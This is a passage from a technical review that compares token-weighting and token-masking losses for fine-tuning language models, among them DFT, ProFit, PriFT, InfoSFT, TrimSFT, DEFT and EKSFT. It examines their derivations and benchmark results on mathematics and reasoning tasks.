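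Here 1[v = y] is 1 when v matches y and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning has gradients of this form, with a reward in place of the fraction. SFT can therefore be read as reinforcement learning in which a match earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 1/p. Wu and colleagues conclude that because this factor becomes enormous when p is small, gradients become disproportionately large and training becomes unstable.

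The identity is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Only the term with v = y is nonzero, and in that term the factor 1/p multiplies the probability p of drawing y, so the product is 1. With p = 0.01, a match would happen once in 100 draws and count 100 times, which averages out to the ordinary gradient that SFT computes directly. The norm of that gradient with respect to the logits is at most √2, however small p becomes. Actually sampling tokens would make the gradient noisy, since 99 draws out of 100 would give zero and the other would give a gradient 100 times too large. SFT avoids this noise because it reads the gold token from the training answer.

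Wu and colleagues describe their comparison with reinforcement learning as "a theoretical lens". Taken that way, it still shows how the two objectives differ in the relative weight they give tokens. Compared with an objective that rewards every match equally, SFT gives a token with p = 0.01 a hundred times as much weight, and a token with p = 0.9 only 1.1 times as much. This doesn't show which objective has the right balance. The method in *HuatuoGPT-3*, for example, removes the same factor of p that DFT adds.

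The derivation also concerns whole answers, whereas DFT weights single tokens. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of weight. Multiplying the loss by the probability of the full answer left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8, about where it started, because the probability of a long answer is practically zero. A weight based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities reached 17.2, and the token-level weight reached 31.6. The full-answer weight is closest to the theory but barely changed the score, so the case for DFT depends on its empirical results.

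### Masking improbable tokens

ProFit, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, uses a threshold τ instead of DFT's gradual weight. A target token enters the loss only if the model currently gives it a probability above τ. ProFit recomputes the mask as the model changes, so a masked token can return to the loss if training on other tokens raises its probability.

Liu, Wu and colleagues justify the mask using labels from Gemini 3 Pro, which classified answer tokens as core (essential) or trivial (replaceable). Core tokens clustered at high probabilities under Qwen3-4B-Base, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two groups have the same distribution of probabilities (p-value 10⁻⁶). However, a particular improbable token may still be core, and the labels depend on one model's judgment.

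For the main experiments, Liu, Wu and colleagues trained for one epoch on 2,000 general instruction examples that a reward model had scored highly. The averages below cover science questions, three mathematics tests and instruction following.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.9 | 41.4 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
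| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.1 | 51.2 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 22.4 | 27.0 |

ProFit has the highest average on every model, but its lead over SFT is 0.5 points on OLMo and 0.3 on Llama, compared with 3 to 11 points on the Qwen3 models. The largest lead, on Qwen3-4B-Base, comes mostly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where SFT lowered the score from 82.5 to 55.4 and ProFit raised it to 87.6. But SFT raised the model's score on the much harder competition problems in MATH-500 from 57.7 to 74.8, so the GSM8K drop seems more likely to come from a change in how the model set out its answers than from a loss of arithmetic ability.

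An ablation reversed the mask and trained only on tokens with p below τ. Scores fell far below those of ordinary SFT. They recovered slightly as τ rose and more tokens entered the loss, but never reached the SFT level. Improbable tokens are therefore not enough to train on by themselves. They could be harmful, but the result is equally consistent with their being useful only alongside the other tokens, as in the reinforcement-learning runs where masking the probable tokens also hurt performance.

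The advantage over DFT did not hold on other training data. Li, He and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics data with low-rank adapters, and DFT scored 2.0 to 5.9 points higher on all three models.

### Why the results for DFT conflict

The sign of the difference between DFT and SFT changes from paper to paper, sometimes for the same model.

| Tests by | Model | Training data | SFT | DFT |
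|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100,000 mathematics answers | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Jia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 mathematics answers | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100,000 mathematics answers | 24.0 | 15.5 |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,000 general instructions | 26.7 | 22.4 |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 2,000 general instructions | 41.4 | 50.3 |
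| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3,000 long reasoning traces | 41.0 | 35.5 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 3,000 long reasoning traces | 39.1 | 36.2 |

(The rows use different sets of tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The third row is MATH500 alone, with greedy decoding.)

Decoding explains only part of the disagreement over Llama. A DFT model with almost no entropy should score about the same with either decoding method, but on MATH500 Wu and colleagues' model scored 27.4 and Sabbaghi and colleagues' scored 15.5. Sabbaghi and colleagues used half the learning rate for this model, which may hurt DFT's performance more than SFT's because DFT already takes very small steps on improbable tokens.

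DFT can be much slower than cross-entropy at learning low-probability tokens. In an example with two candidate tokens, where the gold token starts at p = 0.01 and steps of size 1 are applied directly to the logits, cross-entropy raises p above one half in three steps. DFT takes about 56, nearly all of them while p is still small. A short DFT run therefore won't teach a model anything that depends on such tokens.

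Long reasoning traces seem to contain such tokens. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 traces that open with a special marker and a long stretch of thinking, a format the model would rarely produce unprompted. On AMC competition problems, SFT raised accuracy from 43.7 to 52.4, while DFT lowered it to 38.1 because the model never picked up the format. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained on traces from the same collection, so the same problem may well explain the last two rows of the table. Their DFT models still improved on the original models by 5 to 6 points.

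### How much the model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues propose that the best loss depends on how well the model already predicts the training answers, which they measure by the average gold probability before fine-tuning. This average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics answers. It was about 0.50 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on figfont puzzles, which are synthetic text puzzles unlikely to appear in pretraining data.

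When a capable model assigns a token low probability, the token is more likely to be noise, so the loss should give it less weight. But if a model assigns low probability to all the target tokens, its probabilities don't show which ones are noise, and down-weighting improbable tokens suppresses what the model should learn. Consistent with this, maximizing p, the probability of the target token, beat cross-entropy on mathematics, the two were practically equal on medicine, and cross-entropy won on the puzzles. Within mathematics, maximizing p had a larger advantage with stronger models.

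The mathematics runs included a version of cross-entropy that leaves out tokens with p below 0.2.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy where p ≥ 0.2 | Maximizing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Removing the least probable tokens and training on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy gives nearly all of DFT's gain, so DFT's smooth weighting of the more probable tokens seems to contribute little. This is among the best evidence that improbable gold tokens make SFT less accurate on mathematics, at least by the usual measures.

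Other experiments support the idea that the effect reverses when the model has less prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues tried DFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, whereas DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions. The study that introduced *PriFT* split the tokens of 10,000 medical examples into halves by gold probability. LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4 before training and 33.4 after SFT. It scored 33.8 when trained on only the less probable half and 27.3 when trained on only the more probable half. This is the opposite of the result in the ablation by Liu, Wu and colleagues.

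However, average gold probability over a dataset is a crude measure, because a reasoning trace can have a high average and still depend on a few improbable tokens that begin an unfamiliar format. The models in those runs were good at mathematics, which should have favored DFT, but SFT won. The theory probably needs to apply to kinds of tokens rather than whole subjects. That makes it harder to use, because a developer would have to know in advance which improbable tokens matter.

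### Weights from the starting model

In DFT, the weight depends on a probability that changes during training. A token that starts with a high p receives a large weight, so its probability rises, which increases the weight further. A token that starts with a low p receives a small weight, so its own updates do little to raise its probability, and updates for other tokens can lower it. *PriFT* measured this effect on 64 held-out medical examples during a DFT run. Probabilities soon approached 1 for the fifth of tokens where they were initially highest, and fell toward zero for the lowest groups. The same drift occurred under SFT but was weaker.

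The remedy is to compute the weights once, from the model as it was before fine-tuning, and keep them fixed. The simplest version, PriFT-prob, weights each token by p₀, the starting model's probability for the gold token. In the five-token example, if the source and the starting model both have the probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, training with these fixed weights leads to probabilities proportional to their squares, about 0.54, 0.30, 0.13, 0.02 and 0.001. This distribution is sharper than the source but keeps the main alternatives, whereas DFT would end up putting all the probability on A.

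The results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B show the same contrast. Pass@16 is the share of problems that at least one of 16 sampled answers solved.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 68.6 |

Changing only the source of the probabilities raised pass@16 by 14.8 points. On Qwen3-8B-Base the gain was 6.4 points, but the model still scored 2.6 points lower than where it had started. Freezing the token weights was not enough by itself, since results dropped substantially when the weights came from a model already trained with DFT on 2,000 examples.

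A second version, PriFT-mass, addresses a bias toward easy positions that PriFT-prob shares with DFT. Both rely on the gold token's raw probability, but where several continuations are good, even the best may have a p₀ of only 0.3. PriFT-mass adds up the starting probabilities of all tokens no more probable than the gold one, and trains on the gold token if the total is at least one half. At the five-token position the totals are 1 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.30 for C, so the mask keeps A and B. It also keeps every digit at a position where all ten are equally probable, so it does not reduce the noise from arbitrary digits. PriFT-mass did slightly better than PriFT-prob on both mathematics models.

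These differences matter most if reinforcement learning follows, the use Liu, Sun and colleagues have in mind. Before reinforcement learning, DFT was 13 points ahead of SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base. After the same reinforcement learning, the model averaged 42.7 starting from SFT, 39.6 from DFT and 47.7 from PriFT-mass. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT still led SFT by 3 points after reinforcement learning.

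### Weights that peak in the middle

Several methods from 2026 reduce the weight of tokens with very low or very high probability. The table compares their weights with DFT's, again before multiplication by 1 − p. TrimSFT's weight also depends on the other tokens, so its column assumes that one other token has all the remaining probability.

| Gold probability p | DFT | InfoSFT | TrimSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
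| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0006 |

InfoSFT, the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, comes from a question about budgets. If an update may move the model only a limited distance from where it started, which tokens should it spend that distance on? Their answer is that the update should bring the gold token's probability to the value it has in the source, and no further. With q(y) for that value, the weight is

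w = p · [logit(q(y)) − logit(p)], where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

This ideal weight separates noise from mismatch exactly. If the source and the model assign the same probabilities to the five tokens, the weight is zero whichever token is gold. But q(y) is unknown, so InfoSFT replaces it with a constant of 0.93, about the average probability that models assign to the tokens of their own correct answers. It also sets negative weights to zero. With the constant, the weight no longer depends on how often the source chooses a token, so C gets a weight of 0.79 at p = 0.20 even if the source chooses it only one time in five. The proof that the constant is nearly optimal also assumes gold probabilities below 0.93/e², or about 0.13, while the weight peaks near p = 0.57.

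On MATH500 with greedy decoding, InfoSFT scored 66.2, 69.7 and 27.8 on the three models, ahead of both SFT and DFT each time. It also had the best pass@8. On long reasoning traces it did worse than SFT, as DFT had. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best pass@8 on the AIME 2024 competition, 50.0 compared with 43.3 for two epochs of SFT. This is a difference of only two problems out of 30, but the order still makes sense, because the first epoch makes the new format probable enough for the second to train on.

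TrimSFT, from Jia and colleagues, weights each token by its logit gap Δ, the gold token's logit minus the highest other logit. The weight is exp(−(Δ − 1.5)² / 1.28), a bell curve that peaks when the gold token is about 4.5 times as probable as the most likely other token. Unlike a weight based on p, it distinguishes uncertainty from confident conflict. A gold token with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.17 if eighty other tokens share the remaining probability equally, and 0.0015 if a single other token has all of it.

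TrimSFT had the highest average on five of the six models, though it never led DFT by more than 2.5 points. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, nearly all the benefit came from reducing the weight of hard tokens, those to which the model assigns low probability. Reducing the weight of easy tokens made little difference. With the curve centered at 1, full TrimSFT scored 62.8. Restoring full weight to the easy tokens gave 66.0, and restoring it to the hard tokens gave 28.8.

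Wang, Liu and colleagues arrange many of these losses in one family, which they take from the Tsallis logarithm, a generalization of the ordinary one:

loss = (1 − p^α) / α, with weight p^α

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at α = 1 it maximizes p. They argue that no fixed α suits every token, and first derive one that rises with p, from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. That formula has less effect than its derivation suggests, because α is large only where p is close to 1. If training treats α as a constant in each update, the weight p^α stays between 0.88 and 1. Their main method, DEFT, sets α according to how concentrated the model's whole distribution is. At an uncertain position, α is small, and an improbable gold token keeps nearly its full weight. In a confident conflict, α is near 1, and the same token's weight falls to about p. They report that DEFT beat cross-entropy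 in nearly all subjects, from mathematics to material new to the model.

The paper also states a theorem that the source's own distribution minimizes the expected loss for every α, but this is true only of cross-entropy and not, in general, of the other losses in the family. For α between 0 and 1, the best model probabilities are proportional to q(v)^(1/(1−α)), so at α = ½ they are proportional to the squares of the source's probabilities. Every loss in the family with α above 0 therefore favors a sharper, less varied distribution than the source's.

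### Reversing what fine-tuning has learned

All these weights are zero or positive, so, as Li, He and colleagues point out, they can shrink or enlarge a token's push toward the gold token but never reverse it. If SFT has already taught the model something harmful, a smaller weight only slows the harm.

SCALE first runs ordinary SFT with low-rank adapters, then freezes the model and adapters and trains a small gate for each adapter. The gate multiplies the adapter's correction by a factor λ that can differ from token to token. A λ of 1 keeps the correction, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 exaggerates it. Gate training uses no gold tokens. It only lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, on the assumption that helpful corrections make the model more certain and harmful ones make it less certain. In the paper's simple two-answer example,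 this assumption holds when the model already prefers the right answer. When the model prefers the wrong answer, helpful corrections make it less certain and harmful ones make it more certain.

On five mathematics tests, SCALE averaged 37.8, 43.6 and 36.6 on three Qwen models, compared with 32.8, 37.5 and 34.7 for DFT. The SCALE figures are too favorable because Li, He and colleagues trained gates with 42 ranges for λ and reported the best range for each model as measured on the tests themselves, while DFT's scores involved no such selection. Gates with a fixed range from 0 to 1, which allows no reversal, improved on the adapters alone in mathematics for all three models, which is fairer evidence that the gates have an effect. Extending the range below zero helped further.

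As with DFT, lowering entropy by itself raises the average accuracy of sampled answers, so a test with greedy decoding would be needed to separate better corrections from sharper predictions. SCALE is meant to lower entropy, whereas Liu, Sun and colleagues want to preserve it during fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and add a loss term that keeps it up at the masked tokens.

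## Experiments that select tokens by entropy

The most direct test of the claim about uncertain tokens comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues, whose method, EKSFT, leaves those tokens out of the loss. Other researchers train almost entirely on uncertain tokens and also report good results.

### How EKSFT works

For each batch, EKSFT computes two numbers at every answer token. One is the entropy H. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning:

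KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_v π(v) log(π(v) / π_ref(v))

This divergence is zero where the two models agree and grows as fine-tuning moves them apart. EKSFT masks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% with the highest divergence. On average, half of the masked tokens were in both sets, so EKSFT masked about 27% of all tokens. The lowest share in both sets during training was 0.09, close to the 0.11 expected for two unrelated sets. That minimum probably comes from the first few updates, when the model has barely changed and the divergence ranking is close to arbitrary.

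Masked tokens still influence training through two penalties, each with a weight of 0.05. One encourages high entropy at the masked positions, and the other discourages divergence from the starting model. Neither uses the gold token, so the gradient there is the same whichever next word an answer contains, which removes the noise from a single answer's choice of words.

The penalties hold the masked positions in place but also pull them toward flatter distributions. With equal weights, the sum of the penalties is smallest when π(v) is proportional to the square root of π_ref(v). If the starting model gives five tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the penalties pull them toward 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.07, and the entropy from 1.33 nats toward 1.50. With a real vocabulary, the target would be even flatter, because taking square roots raises tiny probabilities the most.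 The weights are small, so training presumably stops well short of the target.

Liu, Sun and colleagues added the penalties because masking alone didn't protect the masked tokens. The gradients of the other tokens still lowered the masked tokens' entropy and raised their divergence. So the sharpening at uncertain positions can't come only from those positions' own gradients.

The strength of the penalties is slightly unclear because the loss formula averages the cross-entropy over the unmasked tokens, but the pseudocode divides the summed cross-entropy by the number of masked tokens. With 27% of tokens masked, the pseudocode would give the cross-entropy nearly three times as much weight relative to the penalties.

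### Results before and after reinforcement learning

The experiments used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and a collection of 46,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning ran for eight epochs on 3,000 of the traces, or about 375 updates at the stated batch settings. Reinforcement learning then ran for 200 steps on the other 43,000 problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows averages over four competition tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and HMMT 2025.

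| Model | Fine-tuning | pass@1 before RL | pass@32 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@32 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 29.7 | 55.8 | 43.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 41.0 | 63.3 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 31.2 | 60.6 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 39.1 | 70.4 | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | EKSFT | 43.1 | 71.8 | 51.1 | 78.3 |

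EKSFT has the highest average in every column, but the tests are small. Each AIME test has 30 problems, as does HMMT, so one problem moves pass@32 on any of these tests by 3.3 points. The AMC scores are consistent with a set of 83 problems. On Qwen3-4B before RL, EKSFT's lead of 5.1 points in pass@32 amounts to eight more solved problems out of 173, four on HMMT. On Qwen3-8B before RL, the lead is a single problem. After RL, the lead is eight problems on each model, which is more persuasive because the two runs agree.

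It is less clear that the extra variety helped RL. The lead in pass@1 grew during RL on the smaller model, from 0.7 to 1.6 points, but shrank on the larger one, from 4.0 to 2.8. Variety before RL also did not reliably predict accuracy afterward. On Qwen3-4B, PSFT (proximal SFT, which limits how far each update can move the model) had a pass@32 of only 57.4 before RL, but its pass@1 after RL was 45.9, about the same as SFT's 45.8. Starting RL from the DFT model gave a pass@1 of 39.1, worse than RL without any fine-tuning.

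Ordinary SFT also raised pass@32 well above that of the original models, so the loss of variety that EKSFT is meant to prevent appears only with many more attempts. On AIME 2025, the original Qwen3-8B overtook its fine-tuned version at about 140 attempts per problem. EKSFT beat all the other methods on that benchmark beyond 32 attempts with Qwen3-8B and beyond 250 with Qwen3-4B.

In a separate experiment on a different kind of task, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained the models to call software tools and tested them on the BFCL benchmark. EKSFT gave small gains over SFT on real user requests, from 84.4 to 86.2 for Qwen3-4B and from 86.6 to 88.0 for Qwen3-8B. The EKSFT models also declined every request for which no tool was suitable.

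### Parameter drift

Liu, Sun and colleagues also measured parameter drift by counting the parameters that fine-tuning changed by more than a threshold. SFT and IW-SFT, a variant with importance weights, changed the most parameters. EKSFT changed considerably fewer, and DFT and PSFT changed fewer still. But on Qwen3-4B, DFT and PSFT reached an average pass@1 of only 35.5 and 38.6 before RL, so low drift is not a sufficient goal. The researchers conclude that "effective drift", meaning changes that serve the task, is what matters.

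The comparison doesn't show that uncertain tokens cause the drift under SFT, because EKSFT also directly penalizes divergence from the starting model. Smaller gradients may not explain the lower drift either, because the AdamW optimizer rescales gradients, so uniformly smaller ones would produce about the same movement. The drift might instead be lower because successive updates point in less consistent directions.

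Liu, Sun and colleagues did not measure the gradients of single tokens or of the masked group. Such measurements are feasible, since Lv and colleagues plotted token gradients against entropy in reinforcement learning, and Li, Wu and colleagues projected the gradients of token groups onto the full gradient.

### What the ablations separate

Two ablations test EKSFT's masking and penalties separately. One masks the same kinds of tokens as EKSFT but drops both penalties. The other applies cross-entropy and the penalties to every token. The table shows each ablation's average score over the four tests, before RL.

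| Training | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@32 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| Masking only | 39.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 67.0 |
| Penalties on all tokens, no masking | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |

Masking alone did not increase variety on either model. It sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, most clearly on AIME 2024, where pass@1 fell from 46.3 to 41.7 on Qwen3-4B but rose from 41.4 to 45.0 on Qwen3-8B. Random sampling gives each of these scores a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to explain differences of about four points. Variation between training runs might explain them, but the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

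The benefit therefore seems to need both parts. Removing only the entropy reward lowered average pass@32 from 68.4 to 60.9 on the smaller model and from 71.8 to 64.5 on the larger, below plain SFT in both cases. This is consistent with the reward for flatter distributions supplying most of the variety. But Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test the penalties on the selected tokens while keeping the cross-entropy loss there, so masking may be unnecessary once the penalties target the right positions.

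They also varied the share of tokens in each set on Qwen3-4B. As the share rose from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, pass@1 on AIME 2024 fell from 46.3 to 46.0, 45.7 and 45.2, then dropped to 35.0 at 0.4. On AIME 2025 the best value was 33.4 at a share of 0.2, compared with 32.1 for plain SFT. The gains that support choosing 0.2 are therefore small and inconsistent across columns.

As a control, they masked a random 10% of tokens and applied the same penalties to them. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 fell to 35.0, more than 11 points below plain SFT. They take this as proof that EKSFT's benefit comes from its choice of tokens. But EKSFT masks about 27% of tokens, so the control differs in how many tokens it masks as well as which ones. The size of the drop is also surprising, because Li, Wu and colleagues came close to full performance in reinforcement learning with only a random fifth of the tokens.

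The penalties probably explain this. The model predicts most randomly chosen tokens confidently, and without cross-entropy, nothing at those positions opposes the reward for entropy. If the top token has a probability of 0.97 and four others share the rest, the penalties pull the top token toward 0.74, so a long sampled solution is more likely to contain a bad token. The damage was much smaller when the penalties applied to all tokens and cross-entropy stayed in place, with a score of 41.7 on the same test.

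The collapse at a share of 0.4 may have the same cause. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, about half of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning have an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceed 0.672. A mask that covers 40% of tokens by entropy, and more by divergence, must therefore include many tokens about which the model was nearly certain. The random control mainly shows that rewarding entropy at confident positions is harmful, and it provides little evidence about which tokens the cross-entropy should omit.

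### Training only on uncertain tokens

If high-entropy tokens produce most of the SFT update, training on them alone should give nearly the same model as training on all tokens. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested this as a baseline for ProFit, using the same five models and 2,000 examples but computing the loss only on high-entropy tokens. Each score is an average over five tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | High-entropy tokens only | Difference from SFT |
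|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.7 | 28.5 | 28.9 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.9 | 41.4 | 39.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | +0.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 | +0.3 |

Training on high-entropy tokens reproduced SFT's gains and losses on individual tests more closely than similar averages would require. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where SFT improved MATH-500 but damaged GSM8K, training on high-entropy tokens also scored 74.8 on MATH-500 and lowered GSM8K even further, to 46.5 compared with 55.4 for SFT. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the instruction-following score fell from 52.6 to 36.7 with SFT and to 38.0 with high-entropy tokens. DFT and ProFit avoided most of the damage on these two models.

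This is what one would expect if high-entropy tokens drove most of the SFT update, and it is probably the best support for the claim from supervised training. The claim is still an inference, because Liu, Wu and colleagues compared scores, not gradients or parameters. They also don't state what share of tokens they kept. They take the method from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which keeps 20%, but if they kept much more, a close match in scores would be weak evidence.

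Even if the selected tokens are a small share of the total, the result could have other explanations. There was no control that trained on a random sample of the same size, which might have done as well. AdamW makes the updates about as large with few tokens as with many. Much of what the model learns from 2,000 examples may be a format or a typical answer length, which it could learn from almost any subset of tokens.

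Another result in the same paper fits the claim less well. Training only on tokens with a low gold probability, which have the largest logit gradients, gave scores far below SFT's. If gradient size alone determined the update, that run should have resembled SFT too. But an important difference is that the low-probability run skips many tokens the high-entropy run trains on, because the gold token at an uncertain position is often the model's first choice, with a probability of 0.4 or 0.6.

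### Uncertain tokens in distillation

In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes its own answers, and a larger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's distribution toward the teacher's. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) computed the loss on a random sample of tokens, drawn with probability proportional to the student's entropy. Positions where the student was confident could still be drawn, but less often.

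They also tried nearly the opposite, keeping the 10% of tokens that scored highest on disagreement with the teacher multiplied by the student's confidence. These tokens resemble confident conflicts. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Teacher and student | All tokens | 50% by entropy | 20% by entropy | 10% by entropy | 10% confident and disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 76.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 76.1 |
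| Llama, 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

Training on half of the tokens, chosen by entropy, gave better results than training on all of them in seven of nine comparisons when the two AIME tests are included. Peak memory use for the Qwen3 pair fell from 72 to 38 gigabytes. Training on fewer than half of the tokens gave mixed results.

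The last column affects how to read ProFit's baseline. Training only on uncertain tokens or only on confident mistakes can come close to full training, even though the two groups have little in common. A near match therefore doesn't prove that a group was responsible for most of the original update. The choice of tokens still matters somewhat. When Xu and colleagues ranked the Qwen3 pair's tokens by a score that is high if either entropy or disagreement is high, training on the top half reached 79.1 and training on the bottom half reached 72.3.

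They also argue that a large gradient isn't reason enough to keep a token. For the Qwen3 pair, selecting the 10% of tokens with the greatest disagreement, regardless of confidence, gave 74.3, compared with 76.1 for tokens that were both confident and disputed. They attribute the difference to confidence. But the two selections also measured disagreement with the KL divergence taken in opposite directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

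Some of the confident mistakes are real errors, such as a derivation that gives the reciprocal of an angle's cotangent. Others are less clear. In one example, the student computes 16 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 4 and writes 190, where the teacher would have preferred a 6 as the final digit. The correct sum is 200, so the student had already made the error before that digit, and the teacher's correction gives 196, which is also wrong.

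### Uncertain tokens in reinforcement learning

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found larger benefits from favoring high-entropy tokens. The experiments trained three Qwen3 base models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, once with all tokens in the loss and once with only the 20% that had the highest entropy. Using only those tokens raised average accuracy on six tests from 66.6 to 70.7 for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4 to 64.4 for the 14-billion one and from 53.7 to 54.2 for the 8-billion one. Training the 8-billion model on only the other 80% lowered its accuracy substantially. *SRFT* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning performed about as well when low-entropy tokens contributed no gradient.

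The highest-entropy words in the models' reasoning included "however", "suppose" and "because", which often determine where an argument goes next. To test the role of high-entropy tokens, the researchers varied their sampling temperature separately from that of low-entropy tokens. Lowering the temperature for high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for low-entropy ones. Raising it for low-entropy tokens could turn the output into nonsense, which also fits the explanation for EKSFT's failed random control.

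Reinforcement learning largely preserved which positions had high entropy. In the 14-billion-parameter model, more than 86% of the positions that started in the top fifth by entropy were still there at the end, and the most uncertain positions tended to gain entropy. The researchers hypothesize that SFT lowers the entropy of these tokens and that this might explain why it generalizes less well, but they did not measure the change in entropy under SFT.

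### Why both selections can help

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* and the EKSFT paper agree that a model should stay flexible at the points where its reasoning branches, but they recommend opposite token selections because their training signals act differently there.

Suppose "so" and "let" are equally good ways to continue a solution. In reinforcement learning, attempts with either word succeed equally often, so their updates cancel on average and don't systematically favor either word. In SFT on a single answer, every epoch raises the probability of whichever word that answer uses. Reinforcement learning at uncertain positions can thus favor the branches that work, while SFT on a few answers also teaches accidental word choices. Distillation mostly avoids this problem because the teacher's full distribution gives probability to both words.

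The studies also pursue different goals. The table includes EAFT, the method of Diao and colleagues that weights each token's loss by its entropy.

| Study | Treatment of uncertain tokens | Source of the answers | Added penalties | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKSFT | Masked | Another model, 8 epochs | Entropy and divergence | A better start for RL |
| EAFT | Higher weight | Larger model, 10 epochs | None | Less forgetting |
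| ProFit's baseline | Trained alone | Instruction data, 1 epoch | None | Accuracy after SFT |
| *TIP* | Kept more often | The student, with a teacher's probabilities | None | Accuracy of the student |
| *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* | Trained alone | The model itself, with rewards | None | Accuracy after RL |

The better choice of fine-tuning method can depend on whether reinforcement learning follows. Zhu and colleagues compared SFT with their own method, PSFT, which ignores a gold token once its probability has risen 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT scored higher on mathematics after fine-tuning (48.0 against 47.0), but PSFT scored higher after both models received the same reinforcement learning (53.3 against 52.4). The order also reversed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

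In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated 100 million tokens of mathematics for up to 180 epochs of continued pretraining. Accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply. On held-out text, the loss dropped to nearly zero and stayed there for the half of the tokens that the original model predicted best. For the quarter it predicted worst, the loss fell at first and then rose markedly.

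This is close to what the noise account predicts, since a model that memorizes accidental choices should get worse at uncertain positions in new text. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the result to predictable tokens dominating the optimization, but tokens with almost no loss have almost no gradient. They replace some predictable tokens in the model's input with an average embedding, which worked better than standard ways to limit overfitting. This changes the context in every epoch, which should also make the uncertain tokens harder to memorize, so the method may be less opposed to EKSFT than it first seems.

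### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the choice of tokens and the penalties independently. Starting from one model and the same 3,000 traces, researchers could mask the 27% of tokens with the highest entropy, a random 27%, or an equal number of low-entropy tokens whose gold probabilities match those of the first group as closely as the data allow. They would select the tokens before training, so that the groups don't change as the model learns, and run each version with and without EKSFT's penalties. One further run would train on only the high-entropy 27%, and another on only a random 27%.

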